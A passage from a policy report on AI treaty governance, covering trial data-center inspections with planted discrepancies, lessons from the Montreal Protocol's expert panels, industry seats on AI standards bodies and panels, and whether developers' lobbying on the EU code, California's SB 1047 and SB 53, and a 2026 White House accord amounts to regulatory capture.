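Government officials would escort the team, as they would under a treaty. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells its escorts to keep an inspection within its mandate, protect the plant's confidential information and clear up inspectors' doubts. Company engineers would answer technical questions. Whenever the host refused a request, the escorts would record the reason and the alternative it offered, so that negotiators could see which refusals had stopped the team from checking the claim.

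**Planting a discrepancy.** A referee would secretly falsify some of the declarations. The team would know this might happen, but not when or how. Only two or three people at the host company would know, none of them escorts.

The referee could simulate a violation by leaving a real job off the declared list, or by adding the serial numbers of 1,000 chips that aren't in the building. Either would be much cheaper than running a forbidden training job. A random check of 60 serial numbers should expose at least one of the 1,000 false entries about 95 percent of the time. If inspectors do much worse in practice, the procedure has a flaw, such as relying on labels that nobody can read without switching a machine off.

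Before each round, the referee would record the change, or the fact that there was none, in a sealed document. The team would submit its findings before anyone opened the document.

| Measure | How the organizers would calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of planted discrepancies that the team finds |
| False alarms | Share of honest declarations that the team calls false |
| Hours | Working time of inspectors, escorts and company staff, plus any chip-hours lost |
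| Secrets exposed | How much more the team learned about protected subjects than an outsider could guess |

A single successful inspection would prove little. If the team found eight of ten planted discrepancies, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 44 to 97 percent. The team would have to find 29 in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was at least 90 percent. Planting that many would be impractical if each one required moving chips, but a referee who only edits lists could run several rounds in each hall. The rounds would have to vary, because a team that has found one type of false entry will look for it again.

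The organizers need to include rounds in which the host complies, because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by reporting a violation every time. If a treaty covered 200 sites and each was inspected four times a year, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would produce 40 mistaken accusations a year, any of which could cause a diplomatic dispute. The organizers should therefore also record how long the host takes to disprove each false accusation in the trials.

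Lost computing time could cost more than paying the inspectors. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, stopping all 20,000 chips for a day would cost $960,000. If the inspectors could work while the chips kept running, a developer would have much less reason to object to frequent visits.

Leaks of the host's secrets are harder to measure. Before the visit, the host could write 20 questions whose answers inspectors should not learn, such as how many layers a model has or when the company plans to release it. Afterwards the inspectors would answer them, and so would engineers who had seen only public information. If the inspectors got nine right and the engineers four, the visit probably exposed about five secrets. The organizers would have to pay for correct answers, because an inspector who hoped to use a secret later would otherwise pretend not to know it.

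The governments would publish the team's findings, the referee's record and the host's comments together. The host could ask the governments to withhold real secrets, but the team could say whether it thought each redaction was justified, as METR can at Anthropic. A full description of how a discrepancy escaped notice might help someone cheat in future, so that part could go only to governments working on the treaty. The detection rate should be public even if it is embarrassing.

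### What a volunteer could distort

A developer that can choose the site will probably offer a new building with one type of chip, one tenant and excellent records. Even an honest developer might do this, because its staff would want the visit to go smoothly. Inspectors might do well there and then fail in an older building where several customers share a mixture of chips.

Choosing the site at random would help prevent companies from showing only their best one. Each participating company would list all its sites above a certain size, and the organizers would draw one. If a company had ten sites and only one was in perfect order, the organizers would have a 10 percent chance of visiting that one, whereas they would almost certainly visit it if the company chose. Companies would ask to leave out some sites, for instance because a customer does military work there. The organizers could accept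 that, but they should publish the share of the company's chips at the excluded sites, because a good result would mean little if the company had excluded half of its chips.

A host with three months' notice could also rehearse by tidying its records and coaching engineers to give short answers, and the trial would then overstate how well surprise visits work. Some preparation is harmless, since companies would train their staff for real inspections too. To limit the rest, the organizers could agree on a three-month window and announce the site only 24 hours before arrival, the notice period for challenge inspections in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft. The planted discrepancies would also make rehearsal less useful, because staff can't prepare an explanation for a false entry they don't know about.

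The first host's layout could become the standard, giving the host a commercial advantage even if it proposed none of the treaty's text. Suppose its chips sit in separate groups with slow connections between them, and inspectors find this arrangement easy to check. If negotiators then required it in the treaty, the host would already comply, while a rival with a different network might have to rebuild its data centers.

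Negotiators could avoid this by describing the result they want instead of the equipment. A rule might require that inspectors be able to trace every fast connection between groups of chips, and leave each company to decide how to make that possible. They should also test the procedure at several sites before adopting it, including at least one that a developer owns, one that it rents from a cloud provider, and one that uses another maker's chips. If a step worked at only one of them, the drafters would need to rewrite it. Governments should pay the hosts' costs, or only the largest companies will volunteer.

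Trials would need hosts in more than one country. British inspectors at an American site would test the procedure between allies, who already share intelligence. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a result they had no part in producing, and American officials would want to know whether the same methods work in a Chinese data center. East and West Germany held separate trials in 1990, and the United States then tested the approach East Germany had proposed. China and the United States could likewise begin with separate trials under common rules and exchange the results.

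Next, each side would inspect one site in the other's country. Neither government is likely to begin with its best models, so both could use data halls that run only open models, since a visitor gains nothing by stealing weights that anyone can download. The host could add a worthless file for inspectors to try to copy, so that the trial would still test the host's security. A successful exchange would show that the two sides can count chips and check workloads together, but they would have more to prove before either opened a hall containing secret weights.

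Trials like these would also not test whether inspectors could find chips hidden at undeclared sites. And a government would be harder to catch than a referee who has a few weeks to edit a list, because it would have years to plan and could practice against the published procedure. Negotiators should therefore expect real inspections to catch a smaller share of violations than the trials did.

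## Developers' seats on technical panels and standards bodies

Trial inspections would give negotiators detection rates, error ranges and lists of problems, which few diplomats could judge without expert help. Governments often ask a technical panel to assess such results. The panel reports what its experts know and how sure they are, but makes no decisions.

A standards body writes detailed rules, such as how to measure a training run or what an auditor must check. Companies usually follow its standards by choice, but a treaty can make a standard compulsory by referring to it. Similarly, World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

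If a treaty names a specific edition of a standard, such as the 2027 edition, later editions have no effect until states accept them, but if it names the latest edition, the standards body can change states' obligations without their consent. For example, if a new edition counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, a model trained with 1.6 × 10^26 of them would count as using 8 × 10^25 and fall below a licensing threshold of 10^26. A developer might therefore gain more from a seat on the standards body than from one on the technical panel.

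### The ozone panels

People who want industry experts on technical panels most often cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The best known were CFCs, used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans and to clean circuit boards. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* argues that climate negotiators should enlist industry expertise as the Montreal Protocol did. It calls the UN climate panel's assessments of ways to cut emissions "broad, vague, and disconnected from practical problems".

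Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, reproduced by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, requires states to review the treaty's controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. States decide who sits on the panels and set their terms of reference. In 1990 they merged two early panels into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). Harvard's Belfer Center counted 18 TEAP members from 12 countries, drawn from industry, government and universities. Larger committees of experts work under TEAP, and each originally covered an industry that used ozone-depleting chemicals.

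This brought in companies that used the chemicals as well as those that made them. Electronics companies, for example, knew whether they could clean circuit boards without CFCs. Users also helped judge exemptions. In 1992 states agreed that a use was "essential" only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical for society, and had no technically and economically feasible alternative. A government nominates a use, the panel evaluates it and the states decide whether to exempt it.

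Halons, gases used to put out fires, were an early test. Developed countries had to stop producing them from 1994, and some governments asked for exemptions. The halons committee found that alternatives and existing stocks would be enough, even though it included people from the fire-protection industry and the armed forces, who might have been expected to defend their own supply. States allowed no new production for essential uses in 1994.

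The experts had also been right about CFCs. In 1989, when the treaty required states only to halve their CFC use, industry experts on the technology panel reported that states could cut it by more than 95 percent by 2000. States agreed to a full phase-out in 1990.

Users had good reasons to be candid. A company that depended on a chemical that would soon be scarce benefited from finding a replacement early. According to GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, American and Canadian officials, the UN and an industry alliance sponsored a yearly meeting, next to a trade fair for new equipment, where companies presented their progress in eliminating the chemicals. An engineer who claimed there that nothing could replace CFCs might be contradicted by a competitor who had already replaced them.

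*Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) also credits the fact that the experts' advice reached states "unedited and uncensored for political convenience". The description is an admirer's, but it suggests that governments should not be able to edit a panel's findings, because they could remove the awkward ones.

TEAP has more influence than its mandate suggests. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* bars it from recommending policy. But its judgment of whether an alternative is "economically feasible" depends partly on how much extra cost a user should bear, which engineers can't settle by measurement. The panel also helps prepare funding negotiations. In 2022, according to IISD, states adopted terms for a study that would let TEAP start the groundwork for refilling the fund that helps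 developing countries comply.

### Conflicts of interest on the ozone panels

Some companies stood to gain from a CFC ban. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy group, notes that a few multinational chemical companies at first controlled the patents on making HFCs, one of the main replacements for CFCs. Such interests could affect an expert's judgment. CFC asthma inhalers, for example, had essential-use exemptions for years. When the United States ended sales of the most common kind in 2008, patented HFC inhalers replaced cheap generic ones. Experts who worked for patent holders and for generic makers would therefore have had opposite financial interests in whether CFC inhalers were judged essential.

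Patents became less of a problem over time as other companies, some in developing countries, patented their own processes. C2ES adds that users could often choose unpatented solutions, which kept prices down.

Methyl bromide caused more trouble. Farmers used it to kill pests in soil, and many thought the alternatives worked less well, so they had less reason than electronics companies to look for substitutes. States could not agree on exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary one in 2004. The United States received exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 use. It is hard to say how much experts' ties to industry contributed to this, because governments were openly defending their own farmers.

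States tightened the panel's conflict-of-interest rules slowly. They adopted a code of conduct in 1996 and, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19* in 2006, replaced two of its paragraphs with guidelines on disclosing interests. In 2011 they asked TEAP to revise its draft rules on recusal, which means stepping aside from subjects in which one has an interest. In 2012, 23 years after states had endorsed the first panels, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* introduced new terms of reference, a new code and new conflict-of-interest guidelines.

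Members now sign a declaration of interests every year, and the secretariat publishes it. The declarations show that ties to industry do not disqualify anyone. A co-chair of the foams committee declares consulting work for the polyurethane industry, which makes foam. Another member declares the interests of a spouse and a stepson, and discloses that the US government and an industry coalition on halon alternatives pay for the member's participation. The coalition's recent contributors include Chemours, a chemical company that sells halon replacements, and the Alaskan businesses of BP and ConocoPhillips. Oil companies have used halons to protect their Alaskan sites, so the sponsors probably don't all want the same findings.

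### What may be missing for AI

GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* attributes the ozone treaty's success partly to clear stakes, accessible substitutes and a limited number of stakeholders. AI partly meets the last condition, since only a few companies train frontier models. The stakes are less clear, because experts still disagree about how dangerous more capable models would be.

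The biggest difference is that a refrigerator maker could switch to another gas and still sell refrigerators, while a developer that wants the most capable model in the world has no substitute for it. For a narrower purpose, though, a smaller model may be enough, and the essential-use test could work. Suppose a group of hospitals asked for an exemption from the *If Anyone Builds It* ban so they could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that reads scans. Radiologists and hospital engineers could compare it with a model trained within the limit. If the smaller model missed hardly any more tumors, the exemption would be unnecessary. The hospitals' staff would know what patients need and would have little stake in the race between developers.

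Recusal would also be harder. An expert with foam clients can step aside when the panel discusses foam and still help with refrigerators. But a compute threshold affects every frontier developer at once, so employees who stepped aside whenever their employer had an interest would miss the most important discussions. And while anyone could buy and test a new solvent, a developer that learned to build equally good models with less compute would have a commercial reason to keep the method secret.

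### How AI bodies treat company staff

**The UN panel.** The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and publishes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its members' first term runs from February 2026 to February 2029, according to the UN Information Center's Minkara. Some members come from the private sector, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, but all serve in a personal capacity. The founding resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, so no company could have more than two of its people on the panel.

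Governments left much of the AI panel's procedure open. They could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states sets the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. When the General Assembly appointed the AI panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

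Tech Policy Press questions the panel's independence because three rich governments and a private fund built on technology wealth pay for it. The article contrasts the European Medicines Agency, which puts each member's declaration of interests in a searchable public database, with the UN climate panel, where a committee reviews declarations in confidence. Public declarations seem better for AI, because a competitor or journalist could spot an interest that a member left out.

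Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support. Countries nominate representatives to its advisory panel, and the report doesn't recommend specific policies. The Australian government's page on the report's *Second key update* (2025) lists four Australian contributors from civil society and industry, including Harmony Intelligence, a small AI safety company. As contributors, companies can correct mistakes and supply evidence, but the writers decide what to accept.

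**ISO and IEC** publish international standards and share a committee on AI, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by actively participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies can't vote, but their employees join the working groups that write the drafts. OpenAI takes part in SC 42, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

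**The Frontier Model Forum and Appia.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 as their own organization and, with philanthropic partners, committed over $10 million to a fund for safety research, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors. This could give it considerable influence, because a standard may require "adequate" protection of model weights and leave assessors to rely on Appia's criteria for what counts as adequate.

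### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would go further than the Forum. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

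The three companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. If these accounts are right, the companies would run SAFA alone partly because officials declined to join them.

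SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself. The incident rules could matter most for an international agreement, because the United States and China have agreed to report incidents but have not defined them, and they might use SAFA's definition.

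Its choice of staff could create conflicts of interest too. 李 reports that the working group considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as a possible scientific adviser, though it had not approached everyone on its list. METR evaluates both OpenAI and Anthropic. An adviser who also ran an evaluator would help set the terms for that evaluator's work and its competitors'.

SAFA would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The founders don't expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, but could add them later if their models became capable enough. Those developers could then face standards they had no part in writing. Meta's absence is partly its own choice, since Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

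As far as public reports show, SAFA had not launched by early December 2026. An Axios article of 2 December, republished in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

### Four kinds of seat

The same article reports that Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the single principle that humans must always control AI. If states signed a text that short, a technical panel would have to work out what counts as control, and its members would do much of the drafting. Developers could take part in such a panel in four ways.

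| Seat | Knowledge it brings in | Influence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Full member | Current practice, including problems nobody thought to ask about | Shares in every finding and can block one if the panel needs consensus |
| Non-voting member | The same | Can steer the discussion and the wording, but can't block a finding |
| Witness | Answers to the panel's questions, with records to support them | Chooses how to present the facts, then leaves before the panel deliberates |
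| Reviewer | Mistakes in the draft and warnings about unworkable rules | Sees the panel's thinking early, but the panel can reject its comments |

How much power developers gain from seats on a panel depends on its voting rules. Suppose six of a panel's 18 members work for developers. They would need one ally to block a finding that requires a two-thirds majority, but any one of them could block a finding that requires consensus. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) aims for consensus but reports minority views, so a member who disagrees can publish an objection without stopping the report.

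Developers have the least influence over the panel's deliberations when they serve only as witnesses, but a witness may leave out something important that nobody asked about. A non-voting member who heard the discussion could point out the gap. That member could also steer the panel away from a question that would embarrass the company, and the other members might not notice.

Reviewers of a draft can see the whole argument, and the panel has time to check their comments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a similar arrangement for the UN panel, in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. A treaty panel could also let developers object in footnotes, so that states could read each objection next to the finding. It should release drafts to everyone at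 once, because a developer that learned early of a lower threshold could start a large training run before the limit took effect.

The witness and reviewer roles seem the safest default for current employees of companies that the treaty would cover. Non-voting seats make sense in working groups on measurement, where methods change so fast that outsiders may not know what to ask. The ozone panels are a serious argument for full membership, but they worked best where experts' employers had different interests and could test each other's claims. A panel whose industry members all came from three closed developers would lack that protection.

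### Seats for smaller, open-weight and Chinese developers

Larger companies can more easily spare people for this work. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, a record of a session on global AI standards, lists speakers including OpenAI's AI standards lead and policy staff from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A startup with 40 employees would struggle to send an engineer to a dozen meetings a year. The Montreal Protocol pays for experts from developing countries to attend, while other experts rely on employers, governments or sponsors. An AI agreement could also pay for small developers to attend, and let several of them take turns in one seat.

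Open-weight developers would be most useful in discussions of weight security and fine-tuning, because they have seen what people do with published models. Without them, a security standard could easily become the unspoken ban on open models described earlier. But neither open-weight developers nor their closed competitors should decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish. Both could give evidence and leave the decision to people with no product at stake. The Convention on Biological Diversity has a simple version of this rule, under which experts promise in writing to step aside from the relevant discussions or decisions if a conflict of interest is established.

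Chinese developers can already take part in SC 42 through China's national standards body. That body and its American counterpart each have one vote, however many companies send engineers. By contrast, public accounts of SAFA don't mention any Chinese members, so the Chinese government would have little reason to accept its standards in a treaty. A panel for a US-China agreement could have equal numbers of members from each country and a chair from a third country.

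American export rules might make it difficult for developers' engineers to answer a panel's questions directly, since an engineer may need a license to share some technical information with a foreign colleague. Developers could send written answers through their governments instead, but that would be slower, and officials could remove embarrassing facts along with secret ones.

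## Whether companies' calls for regulation amount to capture

Several of the developers that want seats on panels and standards bodies also say they want governments to regulate them. Critics often call this regulatory capture, for the reasons Stigler and Yandle gave. But people use the term for everything from bribery to laws they dislike, so negotiators need a narrower definition to judge whether a particular clause amounts to capture.

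### Influence, benefit and harm

Most definitions of capture have three parts, according to the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. Applied to a single rule, they are:

- influence: the company shaped the rule;
- benefit: the rule serves the company;
- harm: the public is worse off than under the rule that would otherwise have passed.

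The charge of capture holds only if all three conditions are met, and a company's motive alone doesn't establish any of them. A company can hope to profit from a rule and fail to persuade anyone, or it can profit from a rule that the public also needs. A sincere company can also persuade officials to adopt a bad rule. Much of the argument over Amodei's and Altman's proposals is about whether the two men are sincere. Knowing that might help predict what they will ask for next, but it can't show whether capture has occurred.

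Influence is harder to establish than lobbying, because you have to know what officials would have done anyway. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a historical study that found essentially no evidence of improper pressure from existing stations, though many people had come to see the decision as a favor to them. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, partly because it kept costs down. The stations benefited from it, but apparently didn't need to influence anyone to get it.

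Whether a developer benefits from a treaty it lobbied on depends on what the treaty is compared with. If lobbying cuts the treaty's cost to the developer from $10 billion to $2 billion, the developer is $8 billion better off than under the first draft, which is the figure its critics will cite. It is also $2 billion worse off than with no treaty, which is the figure its lobbyists will cite.

Harm to the public is the hardest part of capture to show, because someone has to work out which rule would otherwise have passed, estimate its effects, and decide what counts as good for the public. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of work on the subject, notes that even scholars who define capture this way admit that probably no case meets the definition without controversy.

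AI adds a further difficulty, because the main harm is a disaster that may never happen. Suppose a treaty's original text would have left a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years, and companies weakened the text so that the chance rose to 1.5 percent. They would have raised the risk by half, but the ten years would very probably pass without a catastrophe under either text, so nobody could tell from events that the companies had done any harm.

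Even proven capture would not always be a reason to reject a treaty. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if the rule still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without it. Suppose a treaty would leave the public 70 units better off than no treaty. If companies' changes reduce that benefit by 20, the public still gains 50. States should prefer no treaty only if the changes reduce the benefit by more than 70. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. If they are right, states should usually repair a captured clause rather than reject the treaty.

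### What researchers have found

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about industry influence on US policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* At the time, neither the United States, Britain nor the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

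| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer debate towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet, brief and lobby officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund and supply the researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts, or release only the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Gain from officials' respect for technical skill or fame | 7 |
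| Media capture | Pay for coverage, or win over journalists | 7 |

Only one interview named information overload, in which companies bury officials in documents.

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two doubted it was happening. One thought developers had not yet made enough money from AI to bother protecting their markets. That reason is much weaker now, given the valuation at which Anthropic planned to sell shares in 2026. The other thought legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good point about frontier developers, but not about smaller companies that build on open models.

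Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy. They disagreed about what a good policy would achieve, naming 14 different goals, so they would probably have disagreed about harm too. The sample was small and not random, and the counts show which channels experts considered important, not how often companies succeeded. The interviews are a useful record of opinion in early 2024, but they predate every law and code discussed below.

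*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counted mechanisms of capture reported in the news. It listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two team members then read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they found. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

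The team found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over public debate and evasion of law. Evasion of law includes ignoring or misreading laws on privacy, copyright, labor and competition. Companies and officials most often justified themselves by saying that regulation stifles innovation. That argument appeared in 16 of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

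The results depended heavily on how the team chose its articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. The researchers had collected the forum articles because they dealt with capture, so the Reuters figure is the better guide to ordinary news coverage. It is still a poor measure of how much lobbying occurs, because most lobbying never reaches a newspaper. The readers also found the categories hard to apply. Before discussing their differences, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanism in common in 35.

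Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show that any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome. Under the three-part test, most of the 249 instances are attempts at influence or ways of avoiding existing law. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law without having changed it, and calling this capture makes the word less useful to a treaty negotiator.

Both studies are mainly about companies resisting rules, which Moss and Carpenter think is now more common across US regulation than using rules to keep out competitors. Companies that ask for rules could still be seeking capture, because a company can support a mild rule to avoid a strict one. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to match it. This seems the most plausible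 form of the charge against Anthropic and OpenAI, and the way to test it is to look at how texts changed.

### Four texts and how they changed

Developers had a hand in all four of the following texts, though to very different degrees.

| Text | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Developers must assess the risk of large-scale discrimination | Discrimination is off the list of risks that every covered developer must assess |
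| California's SB 1047 (2024) | The state could seek penalties before any harm; a new agency would oversee frontier models | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat; no new agency |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | No audits |
| White House accord (2026) | No public draft | 308 words, including promises of internal controls and an outside auditor |

#### The EU's code of practice

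The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance. Thirteen independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

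Developers had better access than most of those 1,000 people. They attended separate workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting because, the European Commission said, the code was mainly addressed to them. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, add that towards the end a few leading American companies met privately with the Commission and were the only participants to see the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and the article is an opinion piece. Euronews (2025) reports that two campaign groups, drawing on interviews and lobbying papers, similarly found that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". In one of those papers, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

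The clause on discrimination moved in the direction that companies wanted. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters argued that a general-purpose model has so many uses that the businesses building products on it should answer for human rights violations. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the Act (ANSA, 2025). The final text is a compromise that still leaves fundamental rights off the list of risks developers must always assess, but requires developers to look for other systemic risks that their models might create.

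Developers clearly benefited, since they have fewer risks to assess. They probably influenced the change, but this is unproven because the drafters may have believed their own explanation and the US government was also pressing the Commission to soften the code. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, told IAPP that developers "obtained important concessions", but also said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on rights and copyright.

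Whether the public lost depends on what would have happened without those concessions. The Commission wanted large American companies to sign, so those companies could gain leverage by threatening to refuse. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the threat should not have worked, because the Act binds companies that don't sign, and the Commission could have made the code official without them. If so, Europeans gave up some protection for signatures they didn't need. But if most developers had refused a stricter code, a small office would have had to judge each company's own method of compliance separately, and might have done that badly.

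The list of signatories to the EU's AI code doesn't look like the result of a plot by incumbents. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, names 28 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as smaller rivals such as Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, one of the largest incumbents, is not on the list and announced its refusal five months before the text was final. However, the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so most small signatories accepted much lighter duties than Google did.

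An earlier dispute over the EU's AI Act shows the risk of declaring capture too soon. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, concluded that companies had largely succeeded in keeping requirements for foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, out of the act. Negotiators agreed on such requirements the following month.

#### California's two bills

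California's SB 1047 offers unusually clear evidence of a company influencing a bill. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to state legislators that it would support the bill if they changed it. Its requests included dropping the proposed agency and limiting the state's power to act before a disaster. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted several of its requests in August and publicly credited Anthropic. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

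The changes benefited Anthropic and other developers, which would have faced fewer penalties and no specialized regulator. The amendments might have left the public worse off than the original bill would have, or given a weaker bill a better chance of becoming law. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the revised bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The veto should be judged by the same test as the amendments. Companies that opposed the bill avoided its costs, and if the bill would have prevented serious harm, the public lost more from the veto than from anything Anthropic had requested. But many others also opposed the bill, including academics and members of Congress. Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, including that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The limit he objected to would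 have protected startups, which counts against the charge of capture.

SB 53 followed in 2025 and requires much less of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Legislators also removed a requirement for yearly audits before the bill passed. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final vote, while several industry associations opposed it.

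SB 53 is a good result for developers compared with SB 1047, but SB 1047 was no longer an option after the veto. The realistic options in 2025 were SB 53 with audits, SB 53 without them, and no law. Removing the audits probably did some harm if the governor would have signed the bill with them, but it saved the law if he wouldn't have.

Some of the best evidence about what developers want from SB 53 came after it passed. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, asked other states to copy three elements of the laws in California, New York and Illinois: published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. OpenAI had therefore come to support independent audits, which California had dropped from its bill. But Lehane also warned against "policy creep", meaning added provisions that differ between states, and said that states shouldn't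 carry out highly technical reviews. A common standard would save every developer money. It would also discourage states from passing stricter laws, so developers could prevent strong regulation by supporting a moderate law.

#### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 was voluntary, so whoever drafted it, it could contain only what every signatory company was willing to promise. No draft is public, so it is impossible to tell whether the administration asked for more and companies refused, or it never asked.

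The companies benefited because they could advertise a commitment to safety that no court would enforce. But the text falls well short of what some developers had publicly requested. In June, OpenAI had proposed compulsory government testing, and Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. If companies alone had determined the content, one might expect it to include at least some of these measures. More likely, the text had to suit the most reluctant signatory and a president who opposed slowing down.

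The public would be worse off only if the accord replaced something better. Stricter bills, including the FRONTIER Act, were pending in Congress, and legislators may have felt less pressure to pass them once the companies had signed. But Congress showed little sign of acting soon, and Trump would probably have vetoed strict limits. The accord had at least one practical effect, since OpenAI tied its November program for outside evaluators to it. On the available evidence, the accord was weak, but it is hard to call it captured.

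### Evidence against the charge

The bills that developers supported apply mainly to the largest companies. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 places its heavier duties on developers with high revenue. Such rules are a poor way to keep out startups, because a growing company could afford lawyers by the time it crossed the threshold. This is much stronger evidence against the claim that developers want barriers to entry than against the claim that they want mild rules, since rules that apply only to large companies can still be mild.

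Some proposals would heavily burden the companies that make them. Anthropic postponed a major training run and asked for a compulsory wait before any developer could use a new model to build the next. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen something less burdensome. However, a public proposal imposes no burden until someone enacts it, and Anthropic's draft bill gave officials less power than its earlier framework did. The limits a company accepts in legal text are therefore better evidence of its motives than those it proposes in an essay.

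Opponents of regulation also have financial interests. A developer that expects to catch up, or an investor in smaller AI companies, can save money by persuading legislators that a safety rule is a favor to the leading developers. For this reason, Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to call a rule captured when they hadn't got what they wanted. These accusations can still be correct, but negotiators should ask for the same standard of proof from those who allege capture as from those accused of it.

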